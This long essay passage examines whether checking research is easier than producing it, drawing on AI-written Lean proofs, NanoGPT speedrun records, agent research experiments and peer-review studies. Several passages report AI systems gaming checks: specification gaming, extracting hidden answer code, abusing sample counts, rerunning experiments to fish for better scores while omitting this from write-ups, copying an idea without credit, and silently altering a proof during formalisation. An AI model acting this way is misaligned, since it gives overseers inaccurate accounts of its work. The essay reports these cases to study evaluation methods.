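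2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's statement and found that they were the same.
4. Could the proof rely on a bug in the kernel? Several checkers written by different people in different languages accepted it, including con-leche and con-ron. They worked from an exported copy that contained no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original files could interfere.

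Andrew Sutherland of MIT timed two independent checkers on the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). Con-leche accepted the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 threads, and nanoda took 27 minutes 42 seconds on 80, equivalent to about 3.5 and 37 hours on a single thread. The exported proof fills 61.6 gigabytes, and con-leche needed about 50 gigabytes of memory. Sutherland had to use a newer version of con-leche than the one supplied with Lean, because the supplied version could not handle one construction in the proof. Separate checks at the University of Waterloo finished the next day without errors (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

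Finding the proof took far longer. 凤凰网 dates the work from October 6 to November 16, or 41 days, while Torres cites a Quanta Magazine article describing months of repeated, expert-guided work. Even 41 days is about 18,000 times as long as con-leche took. This compares only elapsed time and leaves out the computing Claude used.

People had done part of the work of checking in advance. They had built Mathlib and agreed on a statement of the hypothesis, and Breitner had supervised Claude's work on con-leche. People can reuse all of this for the next proof, as they can with Wei's answer keys.

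The first version of the proof was also much longer than necessary. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein ran it through six kernels, including slower ones, and all accepted it within five hours.

On the day that Alpöge released his proof, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis, which had no formal version. Torres writes that readers using AI models reported problems in the draft within hours, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that Masullo considers it far from ready. This fits Christiano's view that flaws are easy to confirm once someone has pointed them out. But if the readers had found no problems, the draft would still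 have needed a full check, whereas con-leche's acceptance of Alpöge's proof left very little room for doubt.

### When the formal proof is the large job

Lean can only check a proof that is written in Lean. Alpöge and Claude wrote theirs in Lean, but most proofs exist only in papers and books, and translating one into Lean can take a lot of work.

Mathematicians have known a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem since the 1990s. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete formal version. Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) reports that dozens of AI agents, working under one researcher, wrote it in 11 days. Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at the 13-million-line result. His own computer ran out of memory, and he would not make any claims about the proof until he saw it compile. He got it to compile after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor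 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Its published proof runs to about 15,000 pages. In *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the company Axiom Math reports that dozens of AI agents, directed by its staff, produced a formal version in 24 days. They found errors, most of them minor, in published arguments that human reviewers had accepted, so the formal check was more thorough than the human one in this case.

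In both projects, people already had a proof and used weeks of machine work to make it checkable. That is far less time than the centuries people spent looking for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but far more than the minutes the kernel needs. The size of the checking advantage therefore depends on whether translation counts as producing or checking. If the producer supplies the formal proof, as Alpöge did, the checker is spared almost all of the work; otherwise the checker has to read the paper or have it translated.

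AI has made formalising proofs much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates how long people would have taken to formalise OpenAI's 166-page paper on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. At 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times that for a page of research, the total is 132,800 hours. OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, and the 17 hours may be the elapsed time of many agents working at once. Even so, the difference is large enough to change what people bother to check. Taylor says any mathematician with a subscription to a leading AI model can now verify their own papers.

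### Proofs that people still have to read

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an internal model, in 372 groups of related results. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code. By Buzzard's count, about 45 percent of the manuscripts have some Lean code. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (Eigner, Süli and Hollós, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that about 42 percent of the main results have formal proofs and that some of the others "could have issues".

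Six weeks later, Aaronson observed that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several without one had been wrong. This is good evidence for Lean, although in November Buzzard cautioned that people had not yet systematically run his four tests on OpenAI's code. The small number of retractions is weaker evidence that the unformalised manuscripts are correct, because few people may have read them closely. 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports Aaronson's remark that almost no human had really understood any of the long proofs.

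The article also reports that the model tried about 4,000 open problems, using about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing on each, or about 12,000 hours in total. That is about 32 hours for each of the 372 groups, including the failed attempts. If an expert needed 40 hours to check each of the roughly 400 manuscripts that lack Lean code, checking them all would take 16,000 hours, more than the model spent on all 4,000 problems. Expert hours are also much scarcer than computing hours.

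Checking was far easier for a problem about Landau–Siegel zeros, which would be a particular kind of exception to the generalized Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians had tried for decades to prove that none exist. In October an internal OpenAI model proved it in eight pages. Bill Banks of the University of Missouri wrote a detailed 19-page explanation, Bryce Kerr shortened the argument to six pages using a classical result, and Ben Green of Oxford reduced it to five. 新智元 estimates that any expert could check the five-page version in a few hours.

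These mathematicians had to work through the argument to rewrite it, so their papers are also evidence that it is right. The later proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis alone leads to the same conclusion, since it rules out all exceptions for the functions concerned. A few hours of reading is far less work than decades of human effort. But if the model's search took about three hours, its average, the expert spends roughly as long reading the proof as the model spent finding it.

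The Landau–Siegel proof is also an unusually favourable case. It was short, and the problem was famous enough that several number theorists wanted to study the answer at once. A proof of a less famous result may go unread for a long time.

### The claim, the code and the verdict

Eigner and colleagues distinguish three things in any automated check: the claim the author states in the paper, the artefact the tool runs (such as a Lean file or a statistical script), and the verdict the tool reports. A good tool makes the step from artefact to verdict reliable, but it cannot establish that the artefact expresses the author's claim.

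One of OpenAI's manuscripts claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The accompanying Lean proof is correct, but Buzzard found that it proves Corollary 5.4 of the paper, a lesser result, instead of the conjecture. A reader who knew only that the manuscript came with working Lean code could easily conclude that Lean had confirmed the conjecture, though OpenAI never claimed that. By Buzzard's count, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code.

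How much a person must read to detect such a mismatch depends on the length of the statement, including its definitions, and not on the length of the proof. Mathlib states the Riemann hypothesis in one line:

- for every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero, if s is not a negative even integer and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Readers also need to trust Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, but many people have used and examined it. Axiom's statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library written by AI. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, which fit none of the classification's regular families. One proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, uses more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

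A successful proof is itself some evidence that the statement is right. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that accidentally allows zero. Lean accepts it as a statement, but nobody can prove it, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³ makes it false. If Axiom had defined a sporadic group wrongly, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem that every finite simple group is on the list would be false. Buzzard considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the strongest evidence that its statement is correct. But this reasoning protects only against mistakes that make a theorem false. A definition that was too loose would add extra groups to the list and make the theorem easier to prove.

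Even when Lean confirms the right theorem, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave an AI model a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean. The model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change. Lean accepted the proof, so anyone who took that as confirmation of the written argument would have been mistaken.

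Bastounis and colleagues found smaller mismatches in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations. For example, the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, but the closest Lean theorem needs five and is therefore weaker. They do not say that the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean establishes the main theorem. Aaronson was impatient with people who cite slight deviations between code and paper to dismiss AI proofs. He is right that such deviations don't cast doubt on a theorem that Lean has checked, but they matter to a mathematician who wants to reuse the paper's lemma, because nobody has formally checked the stronger version.

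Bastounis and colleagues also proved that no program can always resolve the ambiguities in mathematical writing correctly. Like the theorems about halting, this result concerns every possible text, and most real statements are probably much easier. Even so, Eigner and colleagues mention a project that translated 26 textbooks into Lean, relied mainly on AI systems to check the meaning, and produced many incorrect statements. Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, support large-scale formalisation but warn that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

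To catch mismatches, Eigner and colleagues recommend settling the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an AI system can't replace a hard claim with an easier one. Someone then translates each artefact back into plain language and compares it with the claim. The auditor also changes one assumption at a time and reruns the check. If the check still passes without an assumption that should matter, the artefact probably never used it.

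The researchers tried the first part of their audit on the claim that the largest value of xe⁻ˣ, for x at or above zero, is 0.37. The maximum is 1/e, about 0.36788. Lean refuted the claim that the maximum is exactly 0.37 and proved that it rounds to 0.37. Checking this claim and one other in Lean took 19 seconds, but only the claim's author could say which reading was intended. The researchers tested only these two claims and did not carry out the full audit. The same AI system wrote the input for all three of their tools, so it could have made the same misreading three times. They warn that agreement between AI systems is not evidence that any of them read the claim correctly.

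### Understanding a proof and judging its worth

A person can know that a theorem is true without knowing why. On November 20, Sutherland's computer checked the formal Riemann proof in minutes. Rubinstein used Claude and two other AI systems to write a guide to the proof. By November 22 the guide had reached 265 pages, but it still rested on thirteen hypotheses that it did not fully prove. Aaronson expects mathematicians will probably need years to explain the ideas for themselves.

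The way AI systems write can make their proofs harder to check. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked for years on the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely fast algorithms can approximate the answers to hard problems. According to 新智元, she said that OpenAI's proof of it was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI. When Sanjeev Khanna and two colleagues published a faster method for connecting all the points of a network at the lowest total cost, they said that AI had generated the main ideas. Aaronson quotes them as saying that they themselves carefully verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

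Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem is important. Mathematicians already agree that the Riemann hypothesis and other famous problems matter, and OpenAI's model worked on problems that people had already posed. But if an AI system chooses its own question, someone has to judge whether the answer matters, and a formal proof doesn't make that judgment easier.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has changed its rules for 2027 in response to AI. The program committee explains in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference now limits each author to five submissions, publishes the submissions with the authors' names, and requires a video for every paper in which an author explains the work. In November 2026 the public list for 2027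 had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for each of the two previous conferences.

The limit would make little sense if reviewers had time to spare. Formal proofs could save them from checking correctness, but they would still have to decide which of the 1,665 papers contain ideas that other researchers should learn. The video moves some of that work to the authors. A reviewer can watch it quickly and see whether at least one author understands the result, although it can't show that the proof is right.

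## Evidence from machine-learning experiments and their replication

Most findings in AI research come from experiments, which Lean cannot check. The typical claim in capabilities research is that a new method gets a better score than an old one. The obvious check is to rerun the experiment, which may take only a few runs, while finding the method may have taken thousands.

### Checking a speed record

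The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, is close to the ideal case of a result that is easier to check than to produce. Contestants train until the model's validation loss, which falls as the model gets better at predicting text it did not see in training, reaches 3.28. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* reports that this took 45 minutes on eight H100 GPUs in early 2024 and about three minutes by January 2025. In May 2026 three Yale students cut the record by 0.6 seconds to 81.2 seconds, as one of them describes in *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026). They needed dozens of failed experiments to get there, but anyone with the same eight GPUs could repeat the run ten times in 14 minutes. A month later, Wang (2026) reported that an AI-driven research project had cut the time to 77.34 seconds.

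Another track of the contest counts training steps instead of seconds. Everyone trains the same 124-million-parameter model on the same data. They may change only the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters after each step) and a few related settings. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes how the company Prime Intellect let two AI agents, Codex and Claude Code, work on this track for two weeks. By the end, Claude Code held the record at 2,930 steps, ahead of a human result of 2,990. Together the agents used about 10,000 training runs and 14,000 GPU-hours.

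Training involves chance because the model's parameters start at random values. A seed is a number that determines those random choices, and runs with different seeds end with slightly different losses. In a later experiment, *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, Prime Intellect accepted a record only if eight runs had an average loss below 3.27859. A recipe with a true average of 3.28 would pass by luck about one time in a thousand. If the losses follow a bell curve, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.0013 between single runs, so the same recipe would pass about one time in seven if the rule tested only one run.

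The search's 10,000 runs took 1.4 GPU-hours each on average, so checking the result with eight runs takes about 11 GPU-hours, or an hour and a half on a machine with eight GPUs. The search took about 1,250 times as much computing. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because the average includes runs that the agents stopped early, but checking still takes far less computing than the search. The claim is only that some recipe reaches the target in 2,930 steps, so running the recipe successfully is enough to confirm it, apart from a small chance of luck.

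Organizers of such contests can set rules that keep results easy to check. For Parameter Golf, *record submissions* lists a limit of ten minutes' training on eight H100s, a minimum improvement over the previous record, and a requirement that luck alone would produce the result less than one time in a hundred. The time limit keeps the contest fair and caps the computing time a rerun needs.

Someone who ran the eight-run test on a thousand recipes, each with a true average of 3.28, would expect one to pass by luck. Prime Intellect found in earlier experiments that some models abused the number of samples to pass the statistical test. A checker can run the winning recipe on eight new seeds, which brings the chance of a lucky pass back to one in a thousand.

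The checker should not expect exactly the same numbers, because small differences in how GPUs carry out arithmetic change the loss even when the code and seed stay the same. Prime Intellect deliberately did not tell its agents this, and they discovered it in 42 of about 100 runs. *rig training logs*, a public collection of records from 342 training runs, warns that a seed alone does not identify a run and that the result also depends on the hardware.

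Repeat runs also can't show that a recipe follows the rules. In a similar contest for image classifiers, *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* measured each solution 200 times. As its title reports, Anthropic's model Fable led in both the contest and "specification gaming", which means satisfying the wording of a task while defeating its purpose. A program that exploits a loophole will do so in all 200 runs, so someone has to read the code to check that it follows the rules.

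### Better than what?

A speed record is a claim about one recipe, but a research paper usually makes the stronger claim that its method beats another method. Proving this requires showing that no settings of the old method would do as well, which one run of the old method cannot do.

In the speedrun, for example, one contestant cut the step count of Muon, the standard optimiser in that track, from 3,325 to 3,250 by changing only its settings. Claude Code's record beat the human result by only 60 steps, less than the 75 gained from this tuning. Comparing a new optimiser with the badly tuned Muon would have overstated the new optimiser's advantage by 75 steps.

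In 2025 Kaiyue Wen and colleagues at Stanford re-tested ten optimisers. Earlier papers had reported that various new optimisers trained language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual choice. Wen's team tuned every optimiser separately, including AdamW, on models of four sizes. The best new ones were about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW on models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast on models with 1.2 billion. The team also found that the ranking of two optimisers could flip late in training, so a checker who stops runs early to save money may get the wrong answer.

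This kind of check takes many training runs because it involves tuning. Suppose an optimiser has three settings and a researcher tries five values of each, or 125 combinations. A producer who tunes the new method and runs the old one once needs 126 runs, while a checker who suspects that the old method was badly tuned needs 125 to find out. The producer should have tuned the old method too, and once somebody has done so and published the settings, later checkers can reuse them. A public leaderboard is useful partly because it supplies a well-tuned baseline for new methods to beat.

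Claims that a method does not work have the same problem. Prime Intellect's agents often tried a new optimiser without first adjusting the learning rate, which controls how much the parameters change at each step, and dropped the optimiser when it did badly. In their first session they gave up on a family of optimisers that includes SOAP. The recipe that later set the record of 2,930 steps used SOAP for part of the model.

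A test can also be too small to support a claim. In 2025 Andreas Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested models trained by reinforcement learning to reason about mathematics. Many papers had relied on a 2024 competition with 30 problems, so each problem was worth 3.3 percentage points. The team found that scores could vary with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when only the random seed changed, and that most of the gains from reinforcement learning were far smaller than reported.

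Thirty problems are too few to compare two models reliably. If two equally good models each have an even chance of solving any problem, the difference between their scores on 30 problems has a standard deviation of about 13 points. With 800 problems it falls to 2.5 points, and a real gain of five points begins to be distinguishable from chance. Asking a model 800 questions takes little compute compared with training it, so this is one of the easier faults to fix. But if the model saw the questions during training, a rerun will repeat the inflated score, and the checker needs new questions.

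Choosing among many attempts by their scores can inflate a result too. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends keeping the score that guides a search separate from the evidence used to decide whether the search succeeded. It cites an analysis of MLE-bench, a set of 75 data-science competitions in which agents submit whichever solution scores best on practice data. Submitting the solution that scored best on the hidden test instead would have raised the agents' medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of that gap must be luck, because picking the highest of many noisy test scores favours solutions that scored well by chance. The gap therefore overstates how badly the agents chose.

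Claims about what a model can do are even harder to check when the model cheats. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to estimate how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected more cheating than with any public model it had evaluated in the same setup, and the estimate depended heavily on how it treated those attempts. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Rerunning the test would not settle how to count such attempts. In November, a METR team reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

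### Larger models

AI developers want to know whether a method will help with the large models they sell, but the speedrun's model is tiny. Some methods carry over to larger models. Muon first appeared in the speedrun, and the developers of the much larger Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 adopted it. But the gains that Wen's team measured shrank as models got larger, so developers can't assume that a result on a small model will hold for a big one.

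OpenRSI, a project that sets larger research tasks for AI agents, lists 5,815 GPU-hours for one training run of an image generator, 18,432 for language models of up to 2.5 billion parameters, and 20,864 for further training of a model with 122 billion. Prime Intellect's agents used 14,000 GPU-hours for all 10,000 runs in their search for the speed record, which is less than a single run of the language-model task. Comparing an old and a new method on that task, with eight runs each, would take about 295,000 GPU-hours, or 21 times as many as the search.

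Checking the claim "this method also helps larger models" can therefore cost far more than finding the method did. A producer with good grounds for that claim would already have paid for the large runs, so this is another case of a producer not doing enough to support a claim. It happens easily, because researchers can only afford to search for methods by trying ideas on small models. Developers can train models of several sizes and extend the trend, which saves money but leaves some doubt about the largest one. They would also like to predict which methods deserve a large run, but that means judging a proposal, not checking a result.

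### When agents do the research

In August 2026 Prime Intellect reported 153 attempts by 18 AI models at the step-counting track. The agents had no internet access and started from a recipe that needed 3,290 steps, while the best human result was 2,600. Fable 5, the most successful model, reached 2,726 after almost nine days on eight GPUs, closing 82 percent of the gap between the starting recipe and the best human result. That attempt used roughly 1,700 GPU-hours, about 150 times as many as eight runs would take at the earlier average.

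A fixed program decided whether each claimed record counted, and the agents could not change the program or the seeds. A separate AI system also looked for cheating every hour, but Prime Intellect stopped using it after it had produced hundreds of reports without finding any. None of the agents invented a fundamentally new method, but a person could trust their step counts after very little work.

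The results were much less reliable when agents had to write up their own findings. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training technique as good as SDPO, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

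On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the improvement that SDPO did. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 percent when the researchers compared scores after similar amounts of time and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Fable's technique gave no real improvement. Both models had repeated nearly identical runs and reported the better scores, although their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol did not mention the repeats in its write-up, and Fable mentioned them only in passing.

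Suppose a useless method's score varies at random around its true level. If a researcher runs the method ten times and reports the best score, that score will be about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average. A checker who runs the method once more has a ten in eleven chance of getting a lower score than the one reported, so one extra run is often enough to raise suspicion. Showing that the method does nothing takes several runs, and Epoch AI's researchers found they had to do this kind of checking for every result.

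They also had to check whether the ideas were new. GPT-6 Astra, a later model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention SDPO, though the model had searched for the name in the code it was given. Rerunning Astra's method would have confirmed its score without showing where the idea came from.

The two experiments show how much work a fixed program saves the checker. But Epoch AI's task and the speedrun differ in ways other than how they were checked, so the experiments don't establish that a fixed program would have kept Fable honest in both.

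Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, went further and gave agents questions with no single score to improve. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how language models' personas are structured and controlled. The other was how to detect that new data differ from the data a model was built for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of access to the model for each question, and separate GPU credits. The people who wrote the two papers then graded the results on the conference's scale.

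The agents did the engineering without help, except for one bug in the surrounding software that people had to fix. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashing machines. But the paper on personas scored 2 out of 6 and the other paper scored 1, both clear rejections. Each agent had spent less than half of its $3,000. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced similar failures.

Several of the faults were kinds that make published gains hard to check. The agent working on personas had to abandon its main claim after it gave a rival method the same training budget. The other agent tested a few signals from inside a model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal could help. Viet Nguyen, who graded that paper, called this a "proof by example". A careful reader can see the gap in reasoning without running any experiments.

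The grading took days of expert time, much less than the months the human authors had spent on the same questions. This fits the view that checking research is easier than doing it. But those months had made the authors good judges, and other reviewers would have needed more time or caught less. The papers were also easy to reject, and confirming that a good paper is right would probably take longer.

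An AI reviewer that the agents consulted found many of the same faults and never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that AI systems may judge research better than they do it, but they add that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. The agents made poor use of the criticism, mostly adding caveats to their claims and keeping the same experiments.

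Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results, unlike Epoch AI in its test. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University got a result closer to Epoch AI's. In *Into the Unknown*, they found integrity defects in 114 of 135 AI-written papers, or 84 percent. At rates like that, a checker can't assume an AI-written paper is sound.

The number of papers makes checking harder. *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system wrote papers for about $15 each and another produced 100 papers in 228 hours. An expert who spent two days on each of those 100 papers would need 200 working days to read them. Most might not be worth reading, but someone would have to identify the ones that are.

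### Whether checking has become the harder half

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team (2026), which develops the Qwen models, argues that checking a program used to be easier than writing it, but that coding agents have reversed this. Agents can easily write complicated programs, while people struggle to confirm that a program does what they wanted. Tests and AI judges only approximate what people want, and people often can't state it fully until they see a program get something wrong. An agent in training then learns to pass these checks without doing what people wanted.

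The team's results show how misleading an easy check can be. Its agents tried to fix bugs in real software, and a task counted as solved if the repaired program passed a set of tests. On three versions of a standard benchmark, the agents solved 40 percent of tasks legitimately and passed the tests on another 29 percent by cheating, for example by looking up the original repair online. About two in five of the apparent successes were therefore false.

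The team then removed tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and began monitoring what the agents did as well as whether they passed. The cheating rate fell to 0.6 percent and the honest rate rose to 61 percent. This is good evidence against relying on tests alone, but it also suggests that checking has not become hopeless, because more automatic checking fixed most of the problem. The 0.6 percent includes only cheating that the team could detect. The team expects stronger agents to find new ways to cheat and says developers will have to keep improving their checks.

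The argument is also a comparison of checking with guessing, as in the example of the untested diet. Writing a program that might work has become very easy, but confirming that it works has not. This matters to managers who receive thousands of guesses and still have to pay to have them checked, but it doesn't show that producing correct programs is easier than checking them.

*SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) reports a preliminary study in which a large model judged a coding agent's proposed actions. Judging every step raised the total cost to 2.32 times that of the agent alone, so the checking cost more than the work, and the agent solved 76.0 percent of its tasks. When the model judged only the closing steps, about 4 percent of all steps, the total cost was 1.29 times that of the agent alone and the agent solved 76.6 percent, so checking the other steps brought no visible benefit.

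### What researchers release

Rerunning an experiment is easy only if the checker has the code. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that carry out some or all of the research process. Code had been released for 83 percent of them, but the seeds or the records of what the system did had been released for only 38 percent. Only 38 percent had any reported method of checking whether their findings were new.

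The missing seeds matter less than the missing records. To test whether a method works, a checker should use new seeds anyway, since the old ones may have been lucky. The old seeds help confirm that the reported runs took place, but only the full records can show how many other runs the producer tried. Such records exposed the repeated runs in Epoch AI's test, where Fable had written that it was repeating runs "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well.

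Prime Intellect's first experiment shows the same benefit on a small scale. Claude claimed that in one session Codex had not repeated its experiments with different seeds. People who checked the logs found that it had, and Claude admitted missing the runs because of how Codex had named them.

Without code, a checker has to rebuild the experiment from the paper's description. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao and colleagues asked agents to do this with known speedrun records, and the leading models of 2025 struggled even with detailed hints. Models have improved a great deal since, but a failed attempt would still be hard to interpret, because either the original method or the checker's version of it could be wrong.

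OpenAI's PaperBench, a 2025 benchmark, asked AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch and split the papers into 8,316 requirements that a judge could mark one by one. An attempt at one paper by the model o1 cost about $400, and an AI judge could grade it for about $66, or about a sixth as much. For people, grading an attempt took nearly as long as making one. Human experts needed tens of hours to grade a single attempt, and doctoral students who tried to replicate some of the papers met about 41 percent of the requirements in 48 hours.

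The AI judge was cheap partly because people had already written the 8,316 requirements, with help from the papers' authors. People can reuse the list for new attempts at the same 20 papers, but they have to write another for any new paper. By contrast, someone who receives a speedrun recipe with its code can start eight runs with one command and read the average when the runs finish.

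## Evidence from tests of human and AI reviewers

Most people who judge a research paper only read it, because rerunning its experiments takes code and computing power. In academic peer review, a journal or conference sends a paper to a few researchers in the same field, who read it, score it and list its faults. An editor or committee then accepts or rejects it. The best-known measurements of peer review's reliability come from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS.

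### Two committees for one paper

In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, picked about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions at random and sent each one to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, give the decisions on the 166 papers that went through the whole process:

| | Second committee accepted | Second committee rejected |
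|---|---|---|
| First committee accepted | 22 | 21 |
| First committee rejected | 22 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74 percent. In 2021 new organisers repeated the experiment with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. The two committees agreed on 77 percent of them, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

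In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike used the 2021 result to argue that research is easier to evaluate than to produce. He estimated that writing a NeurIPS paper takes more than 1,000 hours and that reviewing it takes about 12, with four reviewers spending three hours each. He found the 77 percent agreement remarkable given that reviewing took about a hundredth of the effort of writing.

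The hours are Leike's estimates. The 2021 review form asked reviewers how long they had spent, but Beygelzimer and colleagues don't report the answers. The 12 hours also leave out the time spent by the senior researchers who ran the discussions and the authors who answered the reviews. Even at 50 hours, though, reviewing would take only a twentieth as long as writing.

Committees that reject most papers often agree by chance, which makes the agreement rate less impressive. If two committees each accept a quarter of the papers at random, they both accept 1/4 × 1/4, or 6.25 percent, and both reject 3/4 × 3/4, or 56.25 percent, so they agree on 62.5 percent. The 2021 committees accepted slightly fewer than a quarter, so chance alone would have given 65 percent. Their actual agreement rate of 77 percent is about a third of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

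Even this figure slightly overstates how often the committees agreed, because it counts as agreements 118 of the 882 papers that were withdrawn by their authors after the first reviews. The committees agreed on 73 percent of the other 764.

Leike also mentioned 94 percent agreement on which papers deserved an oral or "spotlight" presentation. One committee chose 29 papers and the other chose 25, but only three papers were chosen by both. The agreement rate is high because both committees rejected nearly all papers for these presentations. Committees picking that many papers at random would also have agreed on about 94 percent.

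Leike compared NeurIPS favourably with OpenAI's data labellers, who agree with one another 70 to 80 percent of the time. But if the labellers choose between two answers, they would agree 50 percent of the time by chance. Their agreement is then about halfway between chance and perfect, which is better than that of the NeurIPS committees after adjusting for chance.

Part of Leike's argument holds. With 882 papers, the difference between 77 percent agreement and the 65 percent expected by chance is far too large to be luck, so a committee can learn something from 12 hours of reading about what another committee would decide. As Leike pointed out, agreement at chance level would have been evidence against delegating research. But a conference programme based on these decisions would be rather arbitrary, because in 2021 each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

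The organisers asked the senior reviewers of the disputed papers why the two committees' decisions had differed. In 48 percent of the answers, the reviewer said that the paper was borderline and there was no real disagreement. In another 45 percent, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee had been right. In some cases one committee had found an incorrect proof, a flawed method or very similar earlier work that the other had missed. The organisers judged that four papers accepted by one committee had a fatal flaw, and rejected them.

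Reviewers also consider whether a paper's work is new and whether it matters, so acceptance is only partly a judgement that the paper's claims are true. Cortes and Lawrence estimated that about half of the variation in review scores came from opinions that other reviewers did not share, after correcting for how harshly each reviewer marks.

The committees could also agree and both be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence give the example of two committees that accept papers based on the number of references in each. These committees would agree perfectly without evaluating the research.

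Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations seven years later to see whether reviewers had picked the right papers. Among 414 accepted papers, the reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations. Among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere, higher scores went with more citations. They concluded that the reviewers were good at recognising poor papers but bad at recognising good ones. However, the accepted papers all had fairly high scores, which makes a correlation harder to detect, and a much-cited paper can be wrong.

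Reviewing does not seem to have become less reliable as the field has grown. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to simulate a second committee's decisions. Submissions grew about 24-fold between 2017 and 2025, but the simulated committees disagreed on 20 to 25 percent of papers throughout, with no clear trend. The true rate may be slightly higher, because the method underestimated disagreement when tested against the 2021 experiment. It predicted 21.9 percent for papers that had received a decision, and the real figure was 26.6 percent.

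### Planting errors

Researchers can measure how many errors reviewers miss by planting errors in a paper before sending it out. Adding a second committee doesn't show how many errors were missed by both.

In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* took a paper the journal was about to publish, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who returned reviews noticed two of the eight on average. Hiding the authors' names or asking reviewers to sign their reports did not help them notice more.

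Sara Schroter and colleagues published a larger test in 2008, in which 607 of the journal's reviewers read papers that each contained nine major errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.6 in the first paper and 3.0 in the third. Some had taken a short training course in between, which made little difference.

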